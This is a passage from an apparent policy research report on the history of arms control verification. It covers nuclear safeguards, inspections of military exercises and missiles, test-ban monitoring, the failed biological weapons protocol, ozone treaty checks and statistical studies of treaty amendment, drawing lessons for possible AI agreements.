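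Joining the IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary. Brazil opposes making it the standard for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. A draft statement for a conference of Non-Proliferation Treaty members described joining as a sovereign decision, but a protocol in force as a legal obligation. Iran never brought its protocol into force. It signed the protocol in 2003 and applied it for about two years, then applied it again from 2016 under its nuclear deal with the major powers. In February 2021, after the United States had left the deal, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the protocol, according to KVIA, an American broadcaster. The agency lost access it had used for five years in one of the countries where it needed that access most.

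A weak first text can last for decades. States with very little nuclear material could sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspended most inspections and the duty to submit an initial report. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that the standard text was too weak and revised it, but each state had to agree to the change. Twenty years later, 13 states still had the old version in force, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion about them. Most have little to inspect, but Saudi Arabia, which has long planned to build nuclear power plants, gave up the old version only in the year to June 2025.

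### Military exercises in Europe

In the 1970s, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, each feared that the other might disguise preparations for an attack as an exercise. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political declaration by 35 states, asked them to announce their larger exercises in advance but gave no one the right to inspect. The Stockholm Document made the rules much stricter in 1986, and its successor, the Vienna Document, is still the basis of the system.

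| | Helsinki 1975 | Stockholm 1986 | Vienna Document 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops |
| Inspections a state must accept each year | None | Three | Three, plus visits to check reported forces |
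| Soviet or Russian territory covered | 250 km inside the western border | To the Urals | To the Urals |

Under the Stockholm rules, a state that doubted what another state's military was doing could demand an inspection, and the other state could not refuse. It had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request, and they had 48 hours to complete the inspection. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

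Helsinki contributed to this result because the 35 states had agreed to keep meeting. The first follow-up meeting, in Belgrade, achieved little. In 1981 the Soviet Union held a very large exercise near Poland and left the number of troops out of its announcement, which gave Western governments a concrete complaint about the Helsinki rules. At the next meeting, in Madrid, the states agreed in September 1983 to hold a conference on stronger measures. Its terms of reference required the measures to cover Europe as far as the Urals and include adequate verification. Moscow had accepted the principle of verification eighteen months before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

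The principle achieved little by itself. The conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984 and made slow progress for two and a half years, partly because the Soviet Union preferred broad declarations against the use of force. Then, in late August 1986, Gorbachev's government sent the chief of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, to announce that it would accept inspections on its territory. The conference finished within a month. The Helsinki and Madrid meetings had provided a conference, a mandate and draft texts, but the concession came from a new Soviet leadership.

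The INF Treaty followed in December 1987 with far more demanding inspections, because it banned an entire class of missiles. Each side first checked the other's declared numbers at the bases and factories. Its inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed and returned to confirm that the sites had closed. After that, each side could make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

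Continuous monitoring at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk dealt with a more difficult problem, because the factory also assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one on a banned missile. American inspectors lived beside the factory, measured what came out of the gate, and could X-ray some of the containers. They stayed under START to monitor long-range missiles, so the monitoring set up for one treaty directly served the next.

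That monitoring ended when START expired in December 2009, and New START did not restore it. INF inspections had already ended in 2001 because the treaty limited them to 13 years, although the ban itself had no end date. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the ban, neither side had been able to send INF inspectors for more than a decade. Strong monitoring can lapse even when no country withdraws from it, if negotiators give it an end date or a later treaty leaves it out.

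The Vienna Document shows a different kind of decline. Its first edition, in 1990, added a yearly exchange of information on forces, and the 1992 edition lowered the thresholds. The numbers in the table have not changed since then, and the annual limit of three inspections dates from 1986. The document also still has an exception to the notice period, which lets a state wait until an exercise begins to announce it if the troops taking part had no advance warning. Russia held very large snap exercises under this exception in the 2010s.

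All participating states, now 57, must agree to any change to the document. Western governments proposed lower thresholds and more inspections after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but Russia refused, citing its relations with NATO. This is close to what the model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom predicts when every member has a veto. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document to ask Russia to explain the forces on its border. Russia did not answer and invaded within two weeks. Other governments could already see the build-up by satellite, so they would have learned little from better rules, though Russia's silence made it clear that it was ignoring its commitments.

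### Nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, but for years each side could only estimate the size of the other's explosions from a distance. The treaty took effect in December 1990, after the two sides measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988 and agreed on rules for further measurements there.

Work on monitoring a complete ban on nuclear tests took place largely outside any treaty. American and Soviet experts had discussed such monitoring since 1958, and in 1959 an American panel called for much more basic research in seismology. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground explosions about as well as the United States had wanted in the test-ban talks of 1963, even though governments never built the global network that experts had proposed. National research budgets funded this progress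 before any agreement required it, though the hope of an agreement helped to justify the spending.

Console recounts in *The GSE Story* that the UN disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976, largely on Sweden's initiative, to work out how countries could cooperate to detect underground explosions. The group met once or twice a year for two decades, and more than 50 countries took part. Every report needed unanimous approval, so any method the group approved had the support of both blocs.

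The group tested its ideas on trial networks. In the first global trial, in 1984, participating countries exchanged simple readings from their stations, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. Such readings are enough to locate an event, but analysts often need the complete record of the ground's motion to tell an explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union was reluctant to share those records routinely, but in August 1986 it proposed doing so. The second trial, in 1991, used complete records. The third began in 1995 and sent data quickly to a central point for analysis, much as a permanent system would. *GSETT 3* (1994), written during the preparations, called this trial an unprecedented global effort.

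Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, ran from 1994 to 1996, after the Cold War had ended and the United States and Russia had stopped testing. According to the Acronym Institute, the negotiating mandate required the committee to take the group's work into account. The treaty's seismic network closely follows the group's design. In January 1996, the Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1996) described seismic monitoring as the best developed of the four planned technologies, largely because of the group.

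The other three technologies help show how much those twenty years mattered. The treaty also provides for 11 stations to detect the sound of explosions in the oceans, 60 to detect low-frequency sound in the air and 80 to detect radioactive particles (Dahlman, *A Treaty's Testing Times*). No group had spent two decades on these technologies, yet the negotiators designed networks for them in under three years, which suggests that long preparation was not strictly necessary. But the designers modelled the three newer networks on the seismic one, so they could reuse much of the organisation that had taken so long to develop.

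The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A commission in Vienna, funded by the states that signed, already operates the monitoring system, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. States cannot demand on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. The treaty is almost the opposite of a weakly verified agreement, because its monitoring works even though its ban on testing is not yet binding.

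The group's history therefore supports preparing early more clearly than it supports signing early. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) cites it as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement, but he cautions that the process took two decades and relied on existing arms control institutions. For AI, he recommends much shorter cycles, which could start with national or unofficial tests of what a monitoring method detects and what secrets it reveals.

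### What the earlier agreements contributed

Soviet policy on monitoring changed in several fields at almost the same time. In July 1986 Moscow let private American scientists install seismometers near its main nuclear test site. In August it offered to share complete seismic records, and in September it agreed to inspections of its military exercises. By the end of 1987 it had accepted American inspectors at its missile factories. Some of these fields had a weak earlier agreement and others had none. If each agreement had separately created demand for stronger monitoring, the changes would probably have come at different times, so the timing fits a single decision in Moscow much better.

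Talks on cutting troops in central Europe opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended in 1989 without an agreement, largely because the two alliances could not agree on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had or how to check. New talks with a wider scope then produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990, which set binding limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft and included extensive inspections. This route, in which governments held out and signed nothing on troop cuts, produced strong monitoring only four years later than the one that began with Helsinki's voluntary notices.

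The comparison is imperfect because the later negotiators could draw on what inspectors had learned under the Stockholm Document and the INF Treaty. Holding out also left the alliances without any agreement on their forces for 17 years, while Helsinki at least led states to announce military exercises. But the case is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the ratchet, in which a weak agreement is a necessary first step.

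Some inspection systems were set up without an institution that had years of practice. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, after signing the INF Treaty, and the first American inspectors arrived at Soviet bases that July. Both governments went from having no missile inspectors to having a working system in about six months. The inspectors' task was fairly simple, since they mostly counted and measured large objects at places the other side had listed. Learning to tell a small explosion from an earthquake, or to find traces of secret enrichment in dust, took years of research and trials. Early joint work therefore seems to have been most valuable where nobody yet knew how to detect a violation. When a government refused to admit inspectors, a change of mind by its leaders mattered much more than earlier agreements.

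## Agreements whose monitoring stayed weak

If a weak first agreement can block a stronger one, the evidence should be easiest to find in treaties whose monitoring has barely changed for decades. Critics most often cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1963 test ban. In both cases other obstacles explain most of the delay, although one clause of the biological convention has given reluctant governments something to bargain with. The ozone treaties have worked fairly well with weak checks. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a strong right of inspection, but none has ever used it.

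### Germ weapons: reports without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention left its members to police each other. A government that suspects a violation can raise it with the suspect or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as research laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. They later added past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

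For decades, most members of the Biological Weapons Convention filed no report in any given year, and 2021 was the first year in which more than half did. By December 2025 the year's total had reached 117, the sixth annual record in a row, according to CBW Events (2025), which publishes daily accounts of the convention's meetings. The convention has 189 members and a support staff of four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

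The rise shows that a reporting habit can spread, but it took 35 years before half the members were reporting, and nobody has the authority to check the reports or the job of analysing them. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a journal article on the system, concludes that the reports have not meaningfully increased confidence that members are complying.

Several governments wanted to go further in 1991. According to Ward's *The BWC Protocol* (2004), the United States blocked formal negotiations because it thought no international system could verify the convention. It agreed only to a study by government experts, called VEREX, which examined 21 possible measures, from satellite images to inspections. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation in the talks that followed, calls the results vague and inconclusive. He thinks the study mainly gave supporters of negotiations something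 to do while they waited for American policy to change.

The US position changed under President Clinton. His administration also doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but it thought more openness about biological work would deter some violations. In 1994 the convention's members set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

### The collapse of the protocol talks

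Every government in the group could block the result, and several had other aims. Russia wanted the protocol to define terms such as "biological weapon" and to set quantities of germs that a laboratory could hold without suspicion. Whether work is banned under the convention depends on its purpose, so a fixed quantity would have let a cheating government safely keep up to that amount. Developing countries wanted aid and easier access to technology. Iran, China, India and Pakistan led a push to replace national export controls with common rules, under which a panel could overrule a country that refused a sale.

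In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text. It combined declarations of certain facilities with visits to some of them and investigations on demand. Its supporters wanted the visits to make a government considering a secret programme less sure that it could keep the secret, though they did not expect visits to catch every cheat.

The United States rejected the text on 25 July. International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001) reproduces the statement by Donald Mahley, the American negotiator. He said the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that their number and locations kept changing. The protocol would have covered a nearly random selection of them, and inspectors would have visited a random selection of those. For example, if a country declared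 a tenth of its facilities and inspectors visited a tenth of the declared ones each year, a given facility would have a 1 per cent chance of a visit in any year. A country that cheated could lower that chance further by working at a site it did not have to declare.

Mahley also said that visits could expose commercial secrets and American research on defences against germ weapons. Washington had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. It therefore refused to negotiate the draft or any further protocol of this kind, as Rissanen (2001) reported that day in *United States Rejects Protocol*.

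James Leonard, a retired ambassador who had helped negotiate the 1972 convention, disagreed. He told Congress, at the same hearing as Mahley (2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*), that the protocol had clear flaws but that completing it would still make the United States safer.

Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. In May, China, Iran and Pakistan had called for a return to the old draft, and Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, calls the American rejection an error and reports that in the two days before it, delegates speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states backed Tóth's text as the basis for a decision. Some of the critics had probably softened since May. But a government can accept a text as a basis and still refuse the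 final version, and one refusal would have been enough to block the protocol. The United States ended the talks, but there might have been no protocol even if it had stayed.

### Whether the convention was the obstacle

Mahley's main objections were about biology, secrecy and export controls. He did not argue that the existing convention made a protocol unnecessary, as someone using a weak treaty to avoid a stronger one might. Washington and Moscow had also been unwilling to accept inspections before the convention existed, since they dropped the British provision for inspections while drafting it.

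The history of chemical weapons gives critics a better argument. Diplomats treated germ and chemical weapons as one subject until Britain proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons in 1968. Governments signed that treaty without inspections in 1972, and it still has no inspectors more than five decades later. On chemical weapons they held out for another two decades, and in 1993 they signed a convention with some of the most intrusive inspections in arms control.

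Chemical weapons are much easier to inspect than biological weapons. Mahley pointed out that a limited number of plants make the ingredients, and that these plants need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. Failing to declare such a plant would itself look suspicious. A useful arsenal of nerve gas also runs to many tonnes, whereas Ward says a few kilograms of a biological agent could kill thousands of people, and a single room could hold the equipment to make it. A government would not even need a stockpile, because it could take over an ordinary pharmaceutical plant and grow the agent within days.

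After the 1991 war, UN inspectors in Iraq had wider powers than any treaty gives, yet Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. One of the inspectors' best leads was evidence that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, than its hospitals could use. Inspectors can therefore uncover a large programme, but in Iraq it took them four years, and the country had been defeated and could not easily turn them away. Few governments would voluntarily accept such intrusive inspections.

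Holding out on chemical weapons also left their production without a global ban for those 21 years, and Iraq used them on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s. A weak ban might not have stopped Iraq, which was already ignoring the 1925 Geneva Protocol's prohibition on using chemical weapons.

Article X of the convention is the best evidence of lock-in. It promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. This gave Iran and others a legal basis for opposing export controls, and they could withhold consent to monitoring until their demands were met. Transfers were still among the most disputed subjects in August 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates have begun to wonder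 whether the Geneva Protocol would be a better forum. One attraction is that the protocol has no equivalent of Article X.

This kind of lock-in comes from what the first treaty promised countries for joining, and has little to do with its lack of inspectors. It also only partly explains why monitoring stayed weak. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors despite having its own article on trade and development, and developing countries would probably have asked for technology in any new treaty on biology. Article X made a difficult negotiation harder, but telling weapons work from ordinary biology would have been difficult even without it.

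### Another attempt since 2022

In 2022 the members agreed to discuss verification for the first time in 21 years. They set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, including possible legally binding measures. The group has 15 days of meetings a year and also works by consensus.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw a political opening because the offer reversed decades of US resistance to such proposals and Russia called it "brilliant". He did not expect AI to solve the technical problem alone, and noted that a growing number of specialists think true verification may be impossible.

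Little followed. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the biological and chemical disarmament blog The Trench, describes the American presentation in Geneva that December. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, suggested using AI to help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI could possibly support verification eventually, but he did not mention AI when he closed by calling for new thinking on how to reach effective verification. The flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), had listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. The United States had not given the working group a paper on how the system would work.

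The members' annual meeting opened the same day and closed that afternoon. Russia raised procedural objections for the third year in a row, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that 119 delegations attended and could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure.

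The working group made more progress. By the end of August 2026 its members had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of their report's text. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists their remaining five days of talks for 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process could implode.

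Even if members agreed on the draft, inspections would not start soon, because the draft provides for another working group to develop possible measures on compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that members were still arguing in August about whether that group could consider legally binding measures, with the United States among those raising questions. The chairman wanted the 2027 review conference to put some decisions into effect at once, because otherwise they might have to wait until the next conference in 2032.

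### The 1963 test ban

A comprehensive ban on nuclear tests seemed close in early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States asked for seven. The two sides needed inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake.

Suppose the Soviet Union had 70 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. With seven inspections, they would have a 42 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the tests, and with three, a 20 per cent chance. Inspectors who could pick out the most suspicious tremors would do better, but with either number a cheat would still have had some chance of escaping detection. Science could not determine how much of that risk was acceptable, and Daley describes each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty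 a government should tolerate.

American opponents of a ban used that uncertainty, pointing out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how well it would hide a test depended on the geology, the cost of digging the cavity and whether other signs would give the test away. Opponents assumed the conditions most favorable to a cheat and argued that any chance of evasion ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and what a country would risk if it were caught.

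The United States and the Soviet Union settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but not underground, where they were hard to monitor. The two countries had conducted about 520 tests by the end of 1962. They conducted more than 1,200 from then until both had stopped in the early 1990s, nearly all underground.

Critics say that without this treaty, public pressure would have forced a complete ban. Public concern certainly fell. The historian Paul Boyer noted in 1984 that 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent in 1964. The treaty probably contributed. Campaigners had won much of their support because of radioactive fallout, which worried parents about their children's milk, and the treaty moved the two countries' tests underground, where they produced very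 little of it. But Boyer also gave other reasons for the decline, including the Vietnam War, which drew activists away.

The reply is that no comprehensive ban was within reach, since even pressure at its height had failed to produce one. The two sides disagreed about how inspectors would work, and by the summer of 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of three inspections. Any treaty also had to get through the US Senate, which approved the limited one by 80 votes to 19. It would have failed if 15 of its supporters had voted against it, and a ban on underground tests would have given the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep testing, a much stronger reason to object.

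Later events support this reply, but they also show that better monitoring would not have been enough to secure a complete ban. Seismologists had roughly met Washington's 1963 demands by the late 1960s, yet serious talks on a complete ban did not begin until 1977, and they lapsed in 1980. The governments mostly wanted to keep developing weapons. The 1963 treaty had the drawback of letting them do so with less protest, but if the 1963 talks had collapsed, they could still have kept testing, including in the open air.

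### The ozone treaties and CFC-11

Members of the Montreal Protocol have repeatedly strengthened its requirements. They replaced the original 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out and adopted five amendments, the latest in 2016, to add substances and rules. They can also speed up cuts in substances already listed by a two-thirds vote that binds all members, if it includes majorities of both developed and developing members. One reluctant member therefore can't hold up tighter limits on its own, although it can under the Biological Weapons Convention.

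The protocol's own checks changed much less. Governments still report their own production and trade, and a ten-member committee deals with suspected lapses. The committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it.

This system missed a large violation. Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using it. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at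 least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. They could not locate the rest, partly because much of the world had no station close enough.

China announced a crackdown, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise. The parties responded by asking scientists where the network of measuring stations had gaps, and did not create an inspectorate. As after Iraq, governments built on the kind of monitoring they already had, but in this case research institutes ran it and had been sampling the air since before the protocol existed.

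The ozone treaties therefore give little evidence for or against starting with weak verification. Governments repeatedly tightened the limits but went on checking themselves, so monitoring didn't get stronger. Production of CFCs nearly ended despite the weak official checks. Companies had found substitutes, poorer countries received money to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

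Late detection was also less dangerous for CFC-11 than it might be for weapons. It took about five years to discover the new emissions, and the damage to the ozone layer was modest, but a secret weapons programme might change the balance of power in less time. CFC-11 also mixes through the air and lasts for decades, so a factory could not hide its emissions from atmospheric scientists by keeping inspectors out.

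### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

Strong terms on paper do not guarantee strong monitoring either. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected member cannot refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

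No member has made such a demand since the convention took effect in 1997, although governments have accused each other of violations many times. One reason, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, is that governments tend not to use the right when a great power backs the suspect. Syria, which joined in 2013 with Russia as its protector, is the obvious example. An accuser also risks embarrassment, because the suspect can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they land and, if they then find nothing, can say they have cleared it.

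Domestic law has also weakened the right. When Congress put the convention into effect in the United States, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. Pakistan later demanded something similar in the biological talks. The American exception makes it harder for the United States to object if other governments claim one too.

The absence of challenge inspections could mean that the threat of one deters cheating, but it plainly did not deter Syria. The organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention instead sent fact-finding missions there from 2014, and in 2018 the convention's members voted, over Russian objections, to let it identify who had used chemical weapons. Its inspectors also routinely visit chemical plants and watched the destruction of every declared stockpile. Chemical monitoring is therefore far stronger than biological monitoring,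 even without challenge inspections. If negotiators hold out for terms like these, as some critics recommend, some of the terms will probably still go unused, much as the IAEA rarely used its right to special inspections.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual patterns of computing to trigger inspections automatically under an AI treaty, so that no government has to make an accusation. Negotiators would have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual, and a government that expected to be inspected would have a strong reason to push for a high threshold.

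## What comparisons of many treaties show

The treaties in the last two sections are mostly famous and may not be typical. Political scientists have also compared hundreds of agreements at a time, usually environmental ones, which are numerous enough for statistical analysis. These comparisons show which treaties change after signature and which provisions discourage governments from joining, but none tracks how monitoring changes within each treaty.

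### Which treaties change

Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, tracked 371 environmental agreements that three or more states concluded between 1945 and 2015. By the end of 2015, members had formally changed 141 of them (38 per cent) by amending the text or adding a protocol. The other 230 still had their original terms, but some were only a few years old.

Members changed a treaty much faster when many of its original signatories had failed to ratify it. In the statistical model, a treaty that none of them had ratified would change at 26 to 42 times the rate of one that all of them had. Few treaties are at either extreme, but the rate is about 40 per cent higher for each additional tenth of the signatories that fails to ratify. Laurens and colleagues think a refusal to ratify alerts the other members to a problem with the terms. China and India, for example, stayed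 out of the Montreal Protocol until its members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for poorer countries.

Treaties also changed faster when more states joined late, with a doubling of late joiners going with a rate of change roughly 30 per cent higher. This is relevant to the advice to start with a few keen members and admit others later, which came from the voting model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. They tested the model on the European Union and twenty environmental agreements and reported results that fit it. But twenty is a small number, and governments may find it easiest to start with a keen few on problems where strict rules were likely anyway. Late joiners are also not always the reluctant ones. Ten countries founded the whaling convention in 1946 to manage their catch. After many countries with no whaling industry had joined, the members amended its rules in 1982 to set the catch limits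 for commercial whaling at zero.

The design of the treaty mattered too. Members changed treaties that provide for amendments or additions about twice as fast as treaties that do not. Regular meetings of the members had no clear effect in the first analysis. The MARPOL convention on pollution from ships distorted that result, because members have changed it more often than any other treaty in the sample although it does not provide for such meetings. When the researchers removed extreme cases, the effect of meetings became clearly positive. In separate analyses of protocols and amendments, treaties with regular meetings gained protocols at 3.4 times the rate of other treaties and amendments at 4.6 times the rate.

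That supports the argument that a standing body helps a weak agreement develop. The argument about experts had less support, because committees that bring in scientists, companies or campaigners had no reliable effect. Treaties that began with more restrictions changed somewhat faster than those that began with few, the opposite of what one would expect if states mainly used changes to strengthen a weak first agreement. But this link disappeared when the researchers separated protocols from amendments.

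All these figures count formal changes, whether or not they improve monitoring. An amendment that adds a pesticide to a list counts as much as one that creates an inspectorate. The figures also leave out decisions members make at meetings. The same method would miss the nuclear safeguards reforms that the IAEA's board made in 1992 and 1995 without changing any treaty.

Most amendments to environmental agreements strengthen them in some way. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a conference paper on 647 environmental agreements, examines 183 randomly chosen amendments. About 60 per cent clearly improved environmental protection or the institutions behind it, another 30 per cent probably did, and only 2 per cent weakened protection. The paper does not report how many improved monitoring.

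The same paper suggests that business interests help treaties grow. Each additional restriction on trade is associated with about 23 per cent more amendments and 15 per cent more late joiners. A possible reason is that restrictions create companies that profit from stricter rules, such as makers of substitutes for a banned chemical. The paper found no clear link between compliance or enforcement mechanisms and the number of amendments, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

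### Amendment rules and vetoes

Negotiators who expect to strengthen a weak agreement later might write amendment rules into it. Of 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015, about half (335) have such rules. Members have amended these treaties 1.42 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for treaties without the rules. But more than half of the rules let any single member block a change.

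| Who can block an amendment | Can a state that dislikes it opt out? | Share of procedures | Median number of members | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | Not needed, since all must accept | 34% | 8 | 0.87 |
| Any member | Yes, after agreeing to its adoption | 20% | 13 | 0.62 |
| Only a large enough minority | Yes | 39% | 38 | 2.75 |
| Only a large enough minority | Usually only by leaving the treaty | 6% | 30 | 1.40 |
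| No rules in the treaty | General treaty law applies | – | 6 | 0.10 |

Members amend treaties more often when no single state has a veto, as the voting model predicts. Part of the difference arises because nearly half of the procedures in the third row apply only to technical annexes, such as lists of chemicals or protected species, which members expect to update.

The first and last rows are harder to explain by the rules themselves. Requiring every member to accept an amendment makes change no easier than general treaty law does, yet treaties with this requirement have had almost nine times as many amendments as treaties with no amendment rule. The most likely reason is that governments write amendment rules into treaties they already expect to change. If so, adding an amendment clause to an agreement will achieve little when its members don't want to change it.

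Letting states opt out makes amendments easier to pass but leaves members under different obligations. In a count of 20 substances that members had added to the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, China had accepted 11, India 8 and Australia none. Opting out would do more damage to monitoring rules than to bans like these, because the states with the most to hide could stay under the old checks. If one member of a six-member treaty rejects new inspection rules, the old rules still apply to 5 of the 15 pairs of members. If two reject them, the old rules apply to 9 pairs.

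An agreement between great powers would probably not have the easier amendment rules anyway. Treaties that include the United States or Russia, and treaties between states of very unequal power, are more likely than others to require every member's consent to an amendment. The mix of amendment rules across treaties has hardly changed in decades.

### Whether monitoring keeps states out

Monitoring provisions did not clearly deter governments from joining the 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that Bernauer and colleagues studied. This bears on a common reason for starting with weak monitoring, which is that governments would refuse to join an agreement with anything stronger. The researchers counted how many states had ratified each agreement by 2006. Agreements with monitoring provisions had about 6 per cent more ratifications than otherwise similar agreements, as did those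 with enforcement provisions, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Agreements with specific numerical targets had 30 per cent fewer ratifications. Aid had by far the largest effect, with more than seven times as many ratifications for agreements that promised assistance to developing countries.

If monitoring does not deter states from joining, a first agreement can attract members without being weakly verified. Negotiators could ask for good monitoring from the start and encourage states to join by setting loose targets or offering money. They would then not have to rely on monitoring improving later.

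However, this evidence isn't strong enough to rely on for an arms control treaty. The data are compatible with agreements that include monitoring getting anywhere from 22 per cent fewer ratifications to 43 per cent more. The researchers also recorded only whether an agreement had monitoring, not how much. They counted the Montreal Protocol, which relies on self-reporting, as having both monitoring and enforcement. The result therefore suggests that governments don't mind filing reports, but it says little about how they would react to foreign inspectors.

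Counting ratifications also misses reluctance that governments express earlier. A government that objects to inspections usually says so during the negotiations, and the others then weaken the inspections or give up. Several governments objected so strongly to the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that there was never a treaty to ratify. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate how much monitoring deters states for this reason.

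Another bias probably works in the opposite direction. In *A springboard or a safeguard?*, Laurens examined 1,137 environmental agreements, including bilateral ones, and found that 38 per cent had monitoring provisions, a category that included national reports and periodic reviews. Laurens also examined amendment rules, joint bodies and channels for outside advice. Such provisions were more common when the partners differed more, measured by their votes at the United Nations and the number of world regions they came from. The chance that an agreement had all four kinds was 9 per cent for the partners furthest apart politically and 2 per cent for the closest.

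Governments that distrust each other therefore tend to write more monitoring into their agreements, and they may also be slower to ratify them. If so, comparing treaties would make monitoring seem to discourage ratification more than it does, because distrust would have caused the reluctance. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger.

### Verification scores for arms control

Statistical work on verification in arms control is newer and rougher. Two analyses came out of a research sprint in April 2026. About 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days working with a database of agreements at Uppsala University in Sweden. Both analyses are useful first looks, but two days is very little time to check how each treaty should be classified.

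Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 agreements a verification score from 0 to 100 based on six features. Four count the most: how many verification tools an agreement provides, how much access inspectors get, whether inspections happen automatically, and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. The other two are the independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means.

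The three highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow: START with 59, New START with 57 and the INF Treaty with 54. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came next with 49. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the rest, but there were many exceptions.

Miars and colleagues attribute the high bilateral scores to symmetry, because each superpower had the same reasons to demand strict checks and the same ability to insist on them. The Iran deal fits this explanation poorly, because seven states negotiated it and only Iran had to accept the inspections. The bilateral scores are consistent with Laurens's finding on environmental treaties that partners who distrust each other may ask for more monitoring. But Washington and Moscow had been rivals for four decades before they agreed to the INF inspections,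 so distrust and symmetry were not enough on their own.

Some of the scores look doubtful. The Antarctic Treaty, which allows on-site inspection, scored 17, slightly less than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The scores also depend on the weights, which users of the team's online tool can change. And the scores are based on what an agreement provides for, so an inspection right that nobody uses can still raise the score.

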